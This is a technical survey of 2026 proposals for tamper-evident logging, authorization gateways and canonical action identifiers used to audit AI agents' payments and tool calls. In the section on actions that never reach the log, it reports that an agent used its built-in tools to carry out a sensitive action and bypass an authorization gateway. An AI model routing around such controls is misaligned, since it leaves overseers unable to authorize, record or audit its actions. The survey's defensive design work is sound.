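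*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a tool gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. The gateway checks who sent the latest instruction and whether that person may use the requested tool, then adds its decision to a hash chain. If the chain breaks, a verification routine reports where, and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong previous digest or an altered entry. The gateway can also export the latest digest for storage elsewhere. Kodathala acknowledges that without this step, someone with full access to the database could rewrite everything unnoticed.

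Privacy law may require a company to erase a customer's data, but deleting an entry would break the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers the decision and a digest of each message, while the message is stored encrypted in a separate column. To erase a message, the gateway empties that column in the message's row, marks the row, and adds an entry about the erasure. The chain still verifies because none of its digests depended on the encrypted column.

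But the digest of the erased message remains, and short messages are easy to guess. Anyone who suspects that the message was "pay Li 4,000 dollars" can hash that sentence and compare the result with the digest. A designer can prevent this by hashing each message together with a random number and erasing the number along with the message.

Most of Kodathala's measurements concern the gateway's decisions. Kodathala tested fifteen language models on eight attacks adapted from a study of misbehaving agents, and the models that completed all eight tests refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models attempted, which Kodathala notes is unsurprising because the policy denied those tools to the caller. In a banking test, the gateway stopped seven payments and other calls that served the attacker, but also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee.

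Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala writes that this time includes two encrypted database writes but elsewhere describes it as the time for a local policy evaluation, so it is a poor guide to how long logging takes. The evidence for the chain itself consists of software tests in which the program detected edits and deletions and still verified the chain after an erasure.

The gateway also issues receipts as QR codes, because people pass receipts around as screenshots. An ordinary signature on an image file failed as soon as anything re-encoded the image, while the QR codes still verified in 94% of trials on average. But the gateway holds the same secret key as the user and could produce a valid receipt itself, so the receipts are weak evidence against the gateway's operator.

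Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) add more layers around the log in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Each event has eight groups of fields, including the proposed action, the approval, what actually ran, and what changed. The recorder writes the event in deterministic CBOR, which they say avoids JSON's problems with numbers, field order and Unicode. It does avoid the problems with numbers and field order, but the standard rules for deterministic CBOR don't merge the two Unicode encodings of é either.

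The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them, a batch called an epoch. It then hashes each tree's root together with the previous epoch's result:

```
R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t-1))
```

Here M(t) is the root of the tree for epoch *t*. The recorder publishes R(t) on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep copies of, so the blockchain serves the same purpose as Surety's newspaper.

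Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and recorded how often each version of the system detected it:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second, conflicting log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

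The chain scored 90% because one of the ten positions was the last event in the log, which has no later entry to expose a change, so the figure doesn't mean that a chain misses a tenth of all edits. The middle columns also overstate how well the designs detect tampering, because the simulated attacker changed events without recomputing the digests that depended on them. An attacker who recomputed them would have escaped both the chain and the trees, as in the three-entry example, and only the published roots would have revealed the change.

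Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds with all features on, compared with 20 for plain JSON logging, so the protection added less than 30 microseconds, mostly from the hash chain. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. These figures are from simulated workloads, but a replay of 38 real events from a coding agent showed a similar pattern, with about 14 microseconds added. Either delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its language model.

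Publishing is the expensive part. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that publishing one root per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite events before the recorder committed them.

They argue that a blockchain is worthwhile when two companies get into a dispute and haven't agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They accept that a transparency log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the companies have agreed on an auditor, though they didn't test either. For example, a company already has a contract with its bank, and could email the bank a signed checkpoint every hour for almost nothing.

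The blockchain also stores only the digest. If the operator loses or withholds the events, the published root proves that a log existed but not what was in it. Auditors therefore need an agreement that gives them access to the events, ideally with a copy on a machine the operator doesn't control.

### Actions that never reach the log, and entries that are false

A gateway can log only the actions that pass through it. When Kodathala connected the gateway to two agent programs and left their built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. Kodathala's remedies are to remove the overlapping tools, block the agent's other network routes, and keep passwords and access keys only on the gateway.

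Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal. Their chain of epochs reveals a missing batch, but not an event someone kept out of a batch before the recorder sealed it. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it runs. This would make a bypass harder but not impossible, and they haven't built it, so an auditor would still need the bank's entry to find a missing payment.

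Digests also don't ensure that an entry is true. Suppose a bug in the operator's software recorded 4,000 dollars in entry 2 from the start, although the agent paid 40,000. The chain would verify, the witnesses would sign the checkpoint, and the bookkeeper's employer could get a valid inclusion proof for the entry. The proof would show only that the log contained the 4,000 figure when the operator issued the checkpoint.

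## Identifiers computed from an action's fields

An auditor can catch a false log entry by comparing it with the bank's entry for the same payment, but must first work out which two entries belong together. An action identifier is a digest-based name for an action that different parties can compute independently, so their records can match even if nobody passed along a shared label. Several proposals for such identifiers appeared in the summer of 2026. Of these, the Canonical Action Identifier (CAID) has the most detailed rules. It comes from the Schrock draft that supplied the invoice 7781 example.

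### Too few fields, too many formats

One of the two problems Schrock wants to solve is the material-fields failure, in which a digest is computed over a record that contains too little information, such as `{"action": "wire"}`. Because this record omits the amount, an operator could take the digest from a signed approval for $4,000 and show an auditor that it matches a transfer of $40,000.

A join failure is a mismatch between the digests of records in different formats. An auditor can't learn anything from this mismatch, even if both records cover everything that matters.

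Each extra field makes a digest commit to more of the action, but both parties also have to write that field in exactly the same way.

### A typed record of the payment

CAID relies on a public list of action types. The definition of each type lists the fields that a record must have and how to write them. For a payment, the type is payment.release.1, and a record of the invoice payment might look like this, with an invented account digest cut short:

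```
{
  "action_type": "payment.release.1",
  "amount": "4000.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "beneficiary_account": "sha256:9b1f...",
  "payment_instruction_id": "INV-7781"
}
```

The amount is a string without thousands separators, and the currency is a standard three-letter code. The account number appears only as a digest, which keeps the number itself out of the record. The memo is optional, and the writer may add fields that the definition doesn't mention. The identifier covers all of these fields, so two companies that agree on every required field will still get different identifiers if only one of them includes the memo.

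The 1 at the end of the type's name is a version number. Once a version is in use, any change to its fields or their meaning has to appear as a new version, payment.release.2. Otherwise an auditor checking an old payment might apply rules that didn't exist when the agent made it. Companies can define private types, but both sides need exactly the same definition.

CAID uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) to turn the record into bytes, but with a stricter rule for numbers. It accepts a number only if its value as a double is whole and no larger than 2^53 − 1. For example, a parser could round account number 9007199254740993 to 2^53. JCS alone would not flag the change, but CAID rejects the rounded number because it exceeds the limit. The rule doesn't catch a parser error that produces a wrong whole number within the limit, such as the 4294967296 that Möller and colleagues saw.

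### Computing and checking the identifier

The program that computes a CAID first checks that the record has a known action type, has all the required fields, and uses the right format for each. It then checks every number, canonicalizes the record, and hashes it. The record `{"action": "wire"}` fails the first check because it has no action type. If someone adds the type `payment.release.1` and nothing else, the program returns four errors, one for each missing field, and no identifier.

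For the tool call that pays invoice 7781, Schrock gives this result:

```
caid:1:tool.call.1:jcs-sha256:FdawgFwgN5tAtiZa-SCkVDrV3dS9w1yeXVQaDaZLQQQ
```

A CAID contains the version of the identifier format, the action type, the method, and the digest in 43 characters. Two CAIDs are equal only if every character is the same, so the format can't allow two spellings of one digest. The 43 characters have room for 258 bits, but a SHA-256 digest has only 256. A program that ignored the two extra bits would accept four different final characters for the same digest. CAID requires those bits to be zero, so each digest has only one valid final character.

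To check an identifier against a record, a verifier parses the identifier, confirms that its action type matches the record's, and recomputes the digest. It then repeats all the checks on the record's fields, because anyone can hash an incomplete record with ordinary software and put the result into a string that looks like a CAID. The digest would match, but the verifier would still reject the record as invalid.

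Comparing action types replaces a type label like the one in the DSSE signature format. Schrock left out the label so that existing formats could keep using the digests they already compute. A verifier that skipped the comparison could accept a payment's digest as the digest of another kind of action.

### Tool calls, and two adapters that disagreed

The current version of the draft, from August 2026, added the type tool.call.1 because of the two adapters from one project whose digests never matched. Schrock doesn't publish the field names they used, but their inputs would have looked something like this:

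```
adapter A: {"args": {"amount_usd": 4000, ...}}
adapter B: {"arguments": {"amount_usd": 4000, ...}, "selector": "..."}
```

One adapter had computed the selector from the arguments, so it added no information. Each adapter could have passed its own tests, since each always gave the same digest for the same call. The fault would appear only when someone compared the two adapters' digests. The strings weren't CAIDs, but Schrock concluded from the incident that a shared scheme can't leave field names to individual programmers.

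tool.call.1 therefore fixes the name "args" and forbids values derived from the arguments. An adapter for the Model Context Protocol, which uses "arguments", has to rename the field before hashing. The arguments must include any defaults that the framework filled in. The record must also name the service that runs the tool, because two payment services might both offer a tool called payment.release, and an approval for one would otherwise match a call to the other. Programs compare the service's name character by character, so a company that wrote the address with a final slash would get a different identifier.

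This type requires only the service, the tool and the arguments, so it can't ensure that the record contains the details of the payment. Suppose the payment tool takes just an invoice number and looks up the amount and beneficiary itself. A record with the arguments `{"invoice": "7781"}` would pass every check and have a valid CAID without specifying either, which is the material-fields failure again. For payments, payment.release.1 is much safer.

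Amounts with cents can also cause trouble, because CAID rejects fractional numbers. If invoice 7781 were for 4,000.50 dollars and the tool took the amount as a JSON number, the call would have no tool.call.1 identifier. Schrock suggests using a type that holds the amount as a string, or a different scheme. Invoices often include cents, so operators who want these identifiers should probably design their payment tools to take amounts as strings.

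### An identifier based on the agent and the time

Etcheverry and Ives (2026), in *Action Reference*, propose an identifier called action_ref that leaves out the payment's details:

```
action_ref = SHA-256(JCS({agent_id, action_type, scope, timestamp}))
```

The agent_id belongs to the agent that finally carries out the action, even if other agents passed the task along. The action_type is a label such as "payment.send". The scope is a free-form description of what the agent intends to act on, and the timestamp gives the time to the millisecond. For the invoice payment, the four fields might be:

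```
{
  "action_type": "payment.send",
  "agent_id": "books-agent.example.com",
  "scope": "invoice-7781",
  "timestamp": "2026-08-20T14:02:11.000Z"
}
```

| Detail | CAID, tool.call.1 | CAID, payment.release.1 | action_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | No | Yes |
| Service called | Yes | No | Only if the scope names it |
| Amount | If the tool takes it as an argument | Yes | Only if the scope includes it |
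| Recipient | If the tool takes it as an argument | Yes, as a digest | Only if the scope includes it |
| Time | No | No | Yes |
| Which occurrence | Optional | Payment instruction ID | Through the time |

If someone changes only the recipient, so that the 4,000 dollars go to a different account, both kinds of CAID change, as long as the tool takes the recipient as an argument. The action_ref stays the same, because "invoice-7781" is still an accurate scope. An operator could write the recipient into the scope, but the rules don't require it. Etcheverry and Ives also forbid using a hash of the intended action as the scope, because a reader who saw only the hash would need another record to recompute it.

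If the agent instead pays the same invoice twice, action_ref does better because the two payments have different timestamps and therefore different identifiers, unless they happen within the same millisecond. Under tool.call.1, they share an identifier unless the operator uses the optional occurrence field. Under payment.release.1, the CAIDs differ if the second payment gets its own payment instruction ID, but are equal if the software reuses INV-7781. An auditor can't tell from the CAIDs whether the second payment was a mistake, but equal CAIDs for two debits are a good reason to investigate.

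The timestamp also makes action_ref harder to compute independently, because every program needs the same timestamp to the millisecond. The bank received the instruction slightly later and has no way to know that timestamp. Etcheverry and Ives write that a policy gate, a screening program and an audit service can each compute the same value without coordinating, but under the draft itself, the gate that approves the action sets the authoritative fields, and later programs must use the gate's value. In practice, the gate issues action_ref, and anyone with the four fields can recheck it. By contrast, a bank could compute a payment.release.1 identifier from its own books if its account format and payment reference matched the operator's.

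The timestamp must end in Z and have exactly three digits after the seconds, because the usual internet standard allows the same moment to be written in several ways. A program that hashes the time as a count of milliseconds gets a different digest, and the draft includes a test for this mistake. Confusingly, the draft does use a count of milliseconds in a second identifier, authorization_ref, for the decision to allow an action.

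Etcheverry and Ives use action_ref as part of a fuller trail, which has a record from before the action, a record of the decision, a receipt from afterwards, and two digests of the arguments. The original_args_digest covers the arguments that the agent proposed, and the effective_args_digest covers those that the software sent. If someone changes the recipient after the first record, the receipt's arguments no longer match the effective_args_digest in that record, although the action_ref still matches. Keeping both digests also lets an auditor distinguish what the model wrote from what the framework added.

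An auditor who compares only action_refs will miss a changed recipient that the full set of checks would catch. The draft's basic receipt format includes neither argument digest, which makes it easy to settle for comparing action_refs alone. The draft also gives no formula for these digests like the one for action_ref, so two adapters could hash the same arguments under different names, as in the case that led to tool.call.1.

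### Converting one format into another

When two companies can't both write the same record, CAID provides mapping profiles. A mapping profile is a file of rules for converting one format into a registered action type. Suppose an auditor has a signed approval and a signed record from the payment service, with different field names. Two profiles could convert them like this:

| Field in payment.release.1 | Field in the approval | Field in the service's record | Rule |
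|---|---|---|---|
| amount | total | amt | Copy |
| currency | ccy | currency | Copy |
| beneficiary_account | payee | to_account | Hash the text |
| payment_instruction_id | order | ref | Copy |

Before the conversion, each record must pass the checks of its own format, and the program may use only fields that those checks covered. Many SAML libraries broke this rule. The auditor must also fix the digest of each profile beforehand. Otherwise the audited party could supply a profile that takes the amount from a harmless field.

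The program then computes a CAID from each converted record and returns one of three results:

- EQUIVALENT_UNDER_PROFILE, if both conversions succeeded and the CAIDs are equal.
- NOT_EQUIVALENT, if both succeeded, with the same action type, but the CAIDs differ.
- INDETERMINATE, if anything prevented a proper comparison, such as a missing field, an unexpected version of a format or a failed signature check.

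Schrock forbids treating "indeterminate" as a match. An auditor shouldn't treat it as a mismatch either, because the program never compared the two actions.

This result would probably be common, because the rules can only copy or hash a value, not convert units or currencies, interpret dates or clean up text. No profile can convert the tool call for invoice 7781, with its `"amount_usd": 4000`, to payment.release.1, because the amount is a number where the type needs a string, and the currency appears only in the field's name. The bank's line, "Debit 4,000.00 USD, account ending 0193", also fails, because it has a comma in the amount and only part of the account number. The bank's internal data may be more complete, but an auditor who has only the statement would get "indeterminate" for a payment that a bookkeeper could match by eye.

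A result of "not equivalent" also needs careful interpretation. If one company writes the amount as "4000" and the other writes "4000.00", both amounts are valid and convert successfully, but the CAIDs differ. A space in an account number has the same effect, because the rule hashes the text exactly as written. Nobody may adjust the text afterwards, but Schrock requires each result to keep the converted record as well as the identifier. An auditor can therefore compare the fields directly and see whether only the formatting differs or the amounts differ by 36,000 dollars.

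Errors in the other direction are more worrying. Suppose the bookkeeper's approval includes the condition "not before September 1", and the profile's author overlooks that field. Because payment.release.1 has no place for the condition, the approval and a payment made in August get the same CAID, and the program reports them as equivalent. Schrock acknowledges that the procedure can't show whether a profile's author identified everything that mattered in the original format.

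A later companion draft, *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026), adds a partial remedy by requiring a list of every field that a conversion drops, each marked as material, not material or unknown. If any field is material or unknown, the result is "indeterminate". This would help with an overlooked condition, since the unmarked field would block the match, but not if somebody had classified the field wrongly.

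### Identifiers from different schemes

Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT-CAID*, defines a rival identifier with almost the same name. It belongs to OASNT, a format for signed tokens in which a person's device confirms that the person approved one particular action. Instead of JSON, Thallapelly writes the action as a single line of text. The draft's example is a payment of 100.00 to the account acct_9:

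```
payment.transfer|amount=100.00&payee=acct_9
oasnt:caid:1:YlHp3M4JIWFPPZIVAwAmYOBOMfUyb2bjE6ve3AD2iaQ
```

When the amount changes to 9000.00 and the payee also changes, the digest begins with "EWy_PVFw" instead, and the software must refuse to pay. Another test checks the boundaries between fields, which were the weak point of Amazon's first signing method. A value that contains an ampersand could look like two values, so the rules put a backslash before any ampersand in a value.

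This scheme covers the recipient, as CAID does, and also gives two identical payments the same identifier. A separate serial number in the token prevents anyone from using one approval twice.

An OASNT identifier never equals a CAID for the same payment, because the two hash different text and start with different prefixes. Thallapelly therefore states that the identifier can't join records across schemes. Schrock forbids comparing them and adds that different identifiers don't show whether the actions differ. The same holds within CAID for identifiers that use JCS and those that use CBOR.

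Schrock, citing Thallapelly's draft, writes that an implementer of another scheme reached this conclusion independently. But Thallapelly credits the observation to Schrock's review of an earlier version, so Schrock is the only source. The conclusion is still correct, because it follows from how the digests work.

The software that releases the money can handle several schemes by computing an identifier under each one from its own record of the payment. It then compares each identifier only with others from the same scheme. An auditor can do the same later, but only if someone kept the full record. If the log stored only identifiers, the auditor would see that they don't match but couldn't find out why.

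AegisAgent wrote its own rules for hashing approved actions instead of using JCS (*ADR-0003*, 2026). The project has programs in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust, and its developers didn't trust four JCS libraries to agree on unusual numbers. They now run the same test cases against all four programs and treat any difference as a failed build. This is a good way to prevent the adapter problem within a project, but it doesn't help with records from other companies. More schemes seem likely. Mih and Sokolov (2026) observe in *Canonical Payload Binding* that independently written systems that send records to SCITT transparency logs keep reinventing a canonical form with an identifier derived from it.

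Etcheverry and Ives give a candid example of the join failure that their draft is meant to solve. The example has three records from three separate producers, all supposedly about the same item: an action_ref on a public blockchain, a check by a program on a test blockchain, and an entry in another ledger. A reader can verify each record separately, but none of them refers to the others, and only the example's own statement connects them.

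### Authority, execution and safety

Anyone who knows the details of a payment can compute its CAID, so finding the right identifier in an approval doesn't show that the bookkeeper approved anything or had the authority to. Schrock states that a CAID does not prove that an action was authorized, executed, safe or wise. A reader has to check the signature on the approval and the policy in force to confirm that the payment was authorized, and the bank's record to confirm that it was executed.

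Toraman (2026), in *The NOA Action Digest*, supports this with a test. The digest covers ten fields, including hashes of the approval record and of the permission to carry out the action. The test uses a forged approval and a forged permission whose signature is all zeros. Recomputing the digest does not expose the forgeries, because they are consistent with each other. Only the separate signature check rejects them, so an auditor who stopped after matching the digests would have accepted them.

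If a valid signature covers a payment.release.1 identifier, and the bank's data produce the same identifier, the signed approval and the bank's entry have the same amount, currency, account and instruction ID. The auditor still has to establish who held the signing key and whether the money stayed where the bank sent it. Binding the approval to the payment before the money moves requires further checks at execution.

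### Guessable data

An account number is easy to guess from its digest, just like a short message erased from a log. If account numbers have eight digits, a computer that hashes a million per second can try all 100 million in 100 seconds. Schrock warns that account, patient and order numbers can be guessed this way and advises designers to use long random references instead.

The same attack works on the whole identifier. Suppose a competitor sees the CAID of the invoice payment in a shared log and already knows the vendor's email address, the payment service and the style of the memos. The competitor can try every whole-dollar amount up to a million in about a second. Schrock recommends treating CAIDs as public values that may appear in logs and web addresses without weakening anything. That seems too permissive for a payment with predictable details, and it fits poorly with the draft's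 own warning. An action_ref reveals less, since it usually doesn't include an amount. But a day has only 86.4 million milliseconds, so someone who knew the other three fields could quickly find out exactly when the agent acted.

Toraman prevents guessing by including a random number of at least 128 bits in each digest. This also gives every attempt its own digest, so two payments of the same invoice never share one. However, the bank can't compute the digest from its own books, because it doesn't have the random number. Toraman therefore puts the digest, or a value derived from it, into a reference field that the outside system already carries. Anyone who later receives the documents needed to check the digest can also find the matching outside record, and nobody can revoke that ability.

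This tradeoff seems unavoidable, because a stranger can guess any identifier that can be computed from the payment's details alone. An identifier that a company, its bank and its auditor can each compute is worth the risk if the records stay between them, but a random number is better for a public log.

### Adoption

All four schemes are in Internet-Drafts by individuals, and the IETF has not endorsed them. The latest versions date from August 2026 and expire in February 2027 unless the authors renew them. Schrock labeled the CAID draft informational in July, then changed the label to one for a proposed standard by August. Authors choose these labels themselves, so the change doesn't mean the IETF has adopted the draft.

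Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, maintains the lists of action types and methods, and he proposes handing them to a neutral body if the IETF adopts the draft. Until then, a company that uses CAID depends on a possible competitor for its definitions, although it can keep a fixed copy. The companion draft describes working software for the wider system, including connections to two outside token formats. Schrock states there that the formats' owners have not reviewed the conversions, and that code from the same team is not an independent implementation or evidence of adoption.

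Etcheverry and Ives list the most users. They name five systems that have adopted action_ref or something compatible, and mark one as in production. One of the five, a framework for evaluating trust in agents, comes from an account named kenneives, so it is presumably Ives's own. Systems counted as compatible could also have identifiers that don't equal an action_ref. Toraman offers a reference program with 33 test cases, 32 of which it must reject, and Thallapelly wrote the OASNT profile from a running program. None of the drafts names a bank or payment company that computes any of these identifiers from its own records, which an auditor of invoice 7781 would need.

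## Reducing differently worded actions to one form

An action identifier works when two programs fill in the same fields. But an agent can pay invoice 7781 by typing a command or by clicking through the bank's website, and the two records share almost no fields. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent publishing data outside a company, which may appear as a shell command (a line of text that tells a computer to run a program) in one system, a tool call in another, and a change in a hosted session in a third.

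For the invoice, the three routes might look like this:

| Route | What the agent emits |
|---|---|
| Shell command | `pay vendor@example.com 4000 --memo "invoice 7781"` |
| Tool call | payment.release, with an amount, a beneficiary and a memo |
| Browser step | `click [1582]` |

The browser step contains the least information. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that the software around the model numbers the elements of a web page, and the model picks a number. Agents that work from a picture of the page give screen coordinates instead. To learn that element 1582 was the "Pay" button, an auditor needs a copy of the page from that moment.

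If the agent paid through the tool, got no confirmation, and paid again through the website, the two payments would have matching identifiers only if someone had first translated the click on the website into the fields of a payment. Two proposals from 2026 aim to automate this translation and give the result a single digest.

### Faramesh's canonical action

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a program that stands between an agent and its tools and permits, defers or denies each action. Before deciding, it converts the action into a Canonical Action Representation. The program extracts the details that affect execution and discards the rest, such as the model's explanation of its choice. It then fills in defaults, replaces each verb with one from a fixed vocabulary, and applies rules about which expressions mean the same thing. Finally, it writes the fields in a fixed order and hashes them.

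The representation has seven fields. For the invoice payment, they might be:

```
Actor:         bookkeeper
Target:        payment service
Operation:     pay
Resource:      invoice 7781
Parameters:    4000 USD, to vendor@example.com
Blast radius:  one payment
Context:       live system
```

The blast radius is an estimate of how much the action could affect.

In Fatmi's example, three proposals to put a payments service into live use get the same canonical form. One is an English sentence, one is a tool call with the verb "deploy" and the environment "prod", and one is a tool call with "release" and "production". Whether they should share one form depends on the company. Some software teams deploy a new version days before releasing it to customers, so for them the two tool calls would be different actions.

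Much of this knowledge has to come from a table of aliases. In another example, the program treats "billing" and "svc_billing" as one service, assuming a trusted alias table links them. Fatmi writes in one place that canonicalization reduces actions with the same meaning to one form, and in another that it enforces only "syntactic and structural equivalence". The second description seems more accurate, since the program looks up equivalences that a person has already chosen. The parser would need more than a table to interpret the English sentence, and Fatmi doesn't explain how it does this.

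Fatmi, who works at Faramesh Labs, also wrote the tests. They ran on one Apple M1 computer with an artificial workload drawn from eight families of tools. In the consistency test, all 10,000 runs produced the same digest. Canonicalization took a median of 0.42 milliseconds, and 95% of cases took 1.70 milliseconds or less. The whole decision, including the policy check and the log entry, took a median of 2.24 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes.

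The consistency result is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that always returned the same digest would also score 100%. Similarly, a program that gave every action the same form would meet all of Fatmi's formal conditions for a canonicalizer. These require each action to have exactly one form, equivalent actions to share a form, repeated runs on the same action to give the same output, and each decision to refer to a particular form.

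Fatmi does write elsewhere that any change in meaning produces a different form. The closest thing to a test of this is an experiment in which all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a new request failed. But the paper doesn't describe how the new requests differed from the old ones, and the permits also expire, which could explain the failures.

### A trailing space and an empty field

Fatmi publishes one trace in full. It has three requests to send the same short email, which differ as follows:

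| Request | Order of fields | Body | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tool, to, subj, body | `"ok"` | None |
| 2 | body, subj, to, tool | `"ok"` | None |
| 3 | tool, to, subj, body | `"ok "` | `{"x": null}` |
| Canonical form | tool, to, subj, body | `"ok"` | None |

All three requests get a digest that begins "6f3c8c1a". The JSON Canonicalization Scheme would also give the first two matching digests, but not the third, because it keeps the space and the empty metadata field.

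Faramesh's result is sensible for an email that says "ok", because no recipient would care about the space, but a rule that is safe for one tool can be wrong for another. A space can be part of a password, and in some update requests an empty value makes the server delete what it has stored. For example, a request to change a payment with `"memo": null` could erase the memo, while the same request without that field would leave it unchanged.

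The canonical form in the trace also lacks the actor, which is one of the seven fields. Fatmi may have simplified the example, but if the program worked this way, two employees who sent the same email would produce the same digest.

A canonicalizer can make a merging error, which gives different actions the same identity, or a splitting error, which gives one action two identities. For example, removing a space in a recorded email risks a merging error, but keeping it risks a splitting error because two programs may record the same email with and without the space.

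If a canonicalizer drops the payment amount, an auditor who looks up the approval for a large payment may find the one for a small payment to the same vendor. The digests match, so the auditor has no reason to look closer. The original requests would expose the error, but Fatmi defines the decision log over the canonical form, not the agent's raw output. An operator who stored only what the log requires would not have the original requests to check.

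Fatmi proves a related limit on what the program can judge. If two proposals have the same canonical form, no procedure that receives only that form can tell them apart. The proof concerns the agent's intentions, but the argument also applies to an auditor who receives only the canonical record.

Merging errors can also stop legitimate work, because Faramesh uses the digest to prevent repeats. After an action has run, Faramesh won't run another with the same digest unless a policy allows it. In a stress test with a million copies of one request, spread over 64 parallel workers, no action ran twice. The rule would stop the agent from paying invoice 7781 twice by mistake. But if a company owes its landlord 2,000 dollars in March and again in April, and the canonical form omits the month, Faramesh would block the April rent.

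Splitting errors usually waste an auditor's time. When a payment and its approval have different digests, the approval seems to be missing and someone has to compare the two records by eye, but the evidence is still there. The error is more serious when the invoice is paid once through the tool and once through the website, because an auditor searching for repeated digests would find none.

Merging is therefore usually the worse error for an audit, at least if the operator has kept the originals. Splitting can be just as bad for a program that blocks forbidden actions, since a rule against one wording would let another through. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) involves the same choice in other agent software. A language model groups a web agent's candidate steps before a vote, and it is told to keep two steps separate if it is unsure.

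### CAVA's fingerprint

Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, proposes a similar conversion with a more explicit formula. CAVA stands for Canonical Action Verification and Attestation. For a raw event *a*, such as a command or a click, it defines an action object C and a fingerprint F:

```
C(a) = (v, r, e, o, k, S, τ, u, m)
F(a) = H(canon(C(a)))
```

H is a hash function, and canon writes out selected fields of the object in a fixed way. The middle column defines each symbol, and the last column applies the definition to the invoice.

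| Symbol | Meaning | Invoice payment |
|---|---|---|
| v | Version of the format | 1 |
| r | Kind of system the agent acted through | Tool server |
| e | Program or tool | payment.release |
| o | Operation | Pay |
| k | Risk category | Payment |
| S | Systems affected | Payment service |
| τ | Whether the action can be reversed | No |
| u | Target | vendor@example.com |
| m | A limited set of further details | |

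The object has no field for an amount. Elsewhere Wang asks for a payment's amount "when available", and the amount could go among the further details. But the fingerprint covers only selected fields, which the paper doesn't list. If the amount isn't one of them, the material-fields failure would occur again.

If the fingerprint covers the kind of system, a payment made by shell command can never have the same fingerprint as the same payment made in a browser. If it covers the program's name, the two will rarely match either. Leaving out both fields would make matches possible, but similar operations on two different services might then get the same fingerprint.

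Wang tested CAVA on 96 scenarios, each written out for four kinds of system (shell commands, tool servers, browsers and hosted agent platforms), which makes 384 variants. The comparison was with two simple methods. One matches the raw text of a command, and the other classifies a command by its first word and the word next to it. These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Checks listed | Raw text | First word | CAVA |
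|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives rewritten actions the same fingerprint | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps different actions apart | 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Doesn't flag harmless commands | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gives comparable results across systems | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Detects risky patterns | 6 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |

On the other four measures, both simple methods scored 0 and CAVA scored 1.

The paper lists only 79 checks across the nine measures, far fewer than 384, and some of them belong to experiments in which Wang removed part of the system. Only eight pairs of actions test for merging errors. Even if those pairs were a random sample, passing all eight would be weak evidence that merging errors are rare. If *p* is the true rate of merging errors, the chance of passing all eight is (1 − *p*)^8, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.31.

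Raw text also scored 1 on keeping different actions apart, as expected, since different actions usually have different text. CAVA's advantage is therefore in recognizing rewritten actions. A comparison with a structured scheme, such as a digest of the tool's name and arguments, would have been more informative than one with methods that were almost certain to fail.

The measure for comparing systems is also weaker than its name suggests. Wang's definition requires the records to have "comparable action semantics", and a checklist for reviewers covers whether a hosted agent's record falls into the same class of action as a shell command. Neither requires the records to have the same fingerprint. The perfect score is good evidence that CAVA labeled its own test cases as the right kind of action, but not that it would give a payment by tool and the same payment by browser the same identity.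 An auditor would need that shared identity to catch the double payment.

Wang wrote all the scenarios and says CAVA will become more credible when other people contribute some. The paper presents the scores as regression evidence, a check that the software still handles known cases, not as a prediction for other companies' systems. Wang withheld the parsers that customers use, the rules for connecting to customers' systems, and the thresholds in companies' policies. These belong to OSuite, the commercial product built around CAVA.

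In OSuite's introduction, Wang reports that similar terminal commands looked identical in the records even when one stayed on the local machine and another reached a live system or the public. The text of a command doesn't always show what it will affect, so even exact matching can merge different actions. According to Wang, the fingerprints now include the effect and whether the action crosses a boundary such as the one between the local machine and a live system, though the published object has no separate fields for these.

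### Agreement and similarity

Consistent results can hide merging errors even in a careful study. Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, labeled what customer-service agents did in 32 retail conversations. They define two steps as the same action if they share an immediate goal, a main output, a change of state and preconditions. The wording and the tool don't matter. Two separate runs of the model Claude applied a list of 24 labels and produced 499 and 491 records. Li and colleagues measured the overlap as

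A = 2*a* / (2*a* + *p* + *q*)

where *a* counts the labels that both runs gave to the same event, and *p* and *q* count those that only one run gave. The result was 0.982, which corresponds to 486 matches.

Li and colleagues then merged all the labels into one, so that every step counted as the same action. The overlap rose slightly to 0.986, or 488 matches, even though the labels were now useless. Li and colleagues say that their figure measures repeatability, not accuracy, and that no person had labeled the conversations for comparison. Fatmi's single digest from 10,000 runs does not establish accuracy either.

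Whether two actions count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Their definition leaves out which order or product an agent changed, because the aim is to study how agents work. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) likewise compares shell commands by their structure, not by the file paths or values in them. This helps in training an agent, because deleting one file takes the same skill as deleting another, but an auditor who wants to know which file the agent deleted would need the path.

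Some researchers avoid a yes-or-no answer. *AgentLens* (2026), a system for evaluating coding agents, gives a confidence of 1.0 when two steps have the same hash and between 0.70 and 0.85 when two terminal commands are merely similar. To count as similar, the commands must do the same kind of job, and the words they share must make up more than half of all the words in either. Take three commands that search for "7781" in different files:

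```
A: grep 7781 march april
B: grep 7781 april may
C: grep 7781 may june
```

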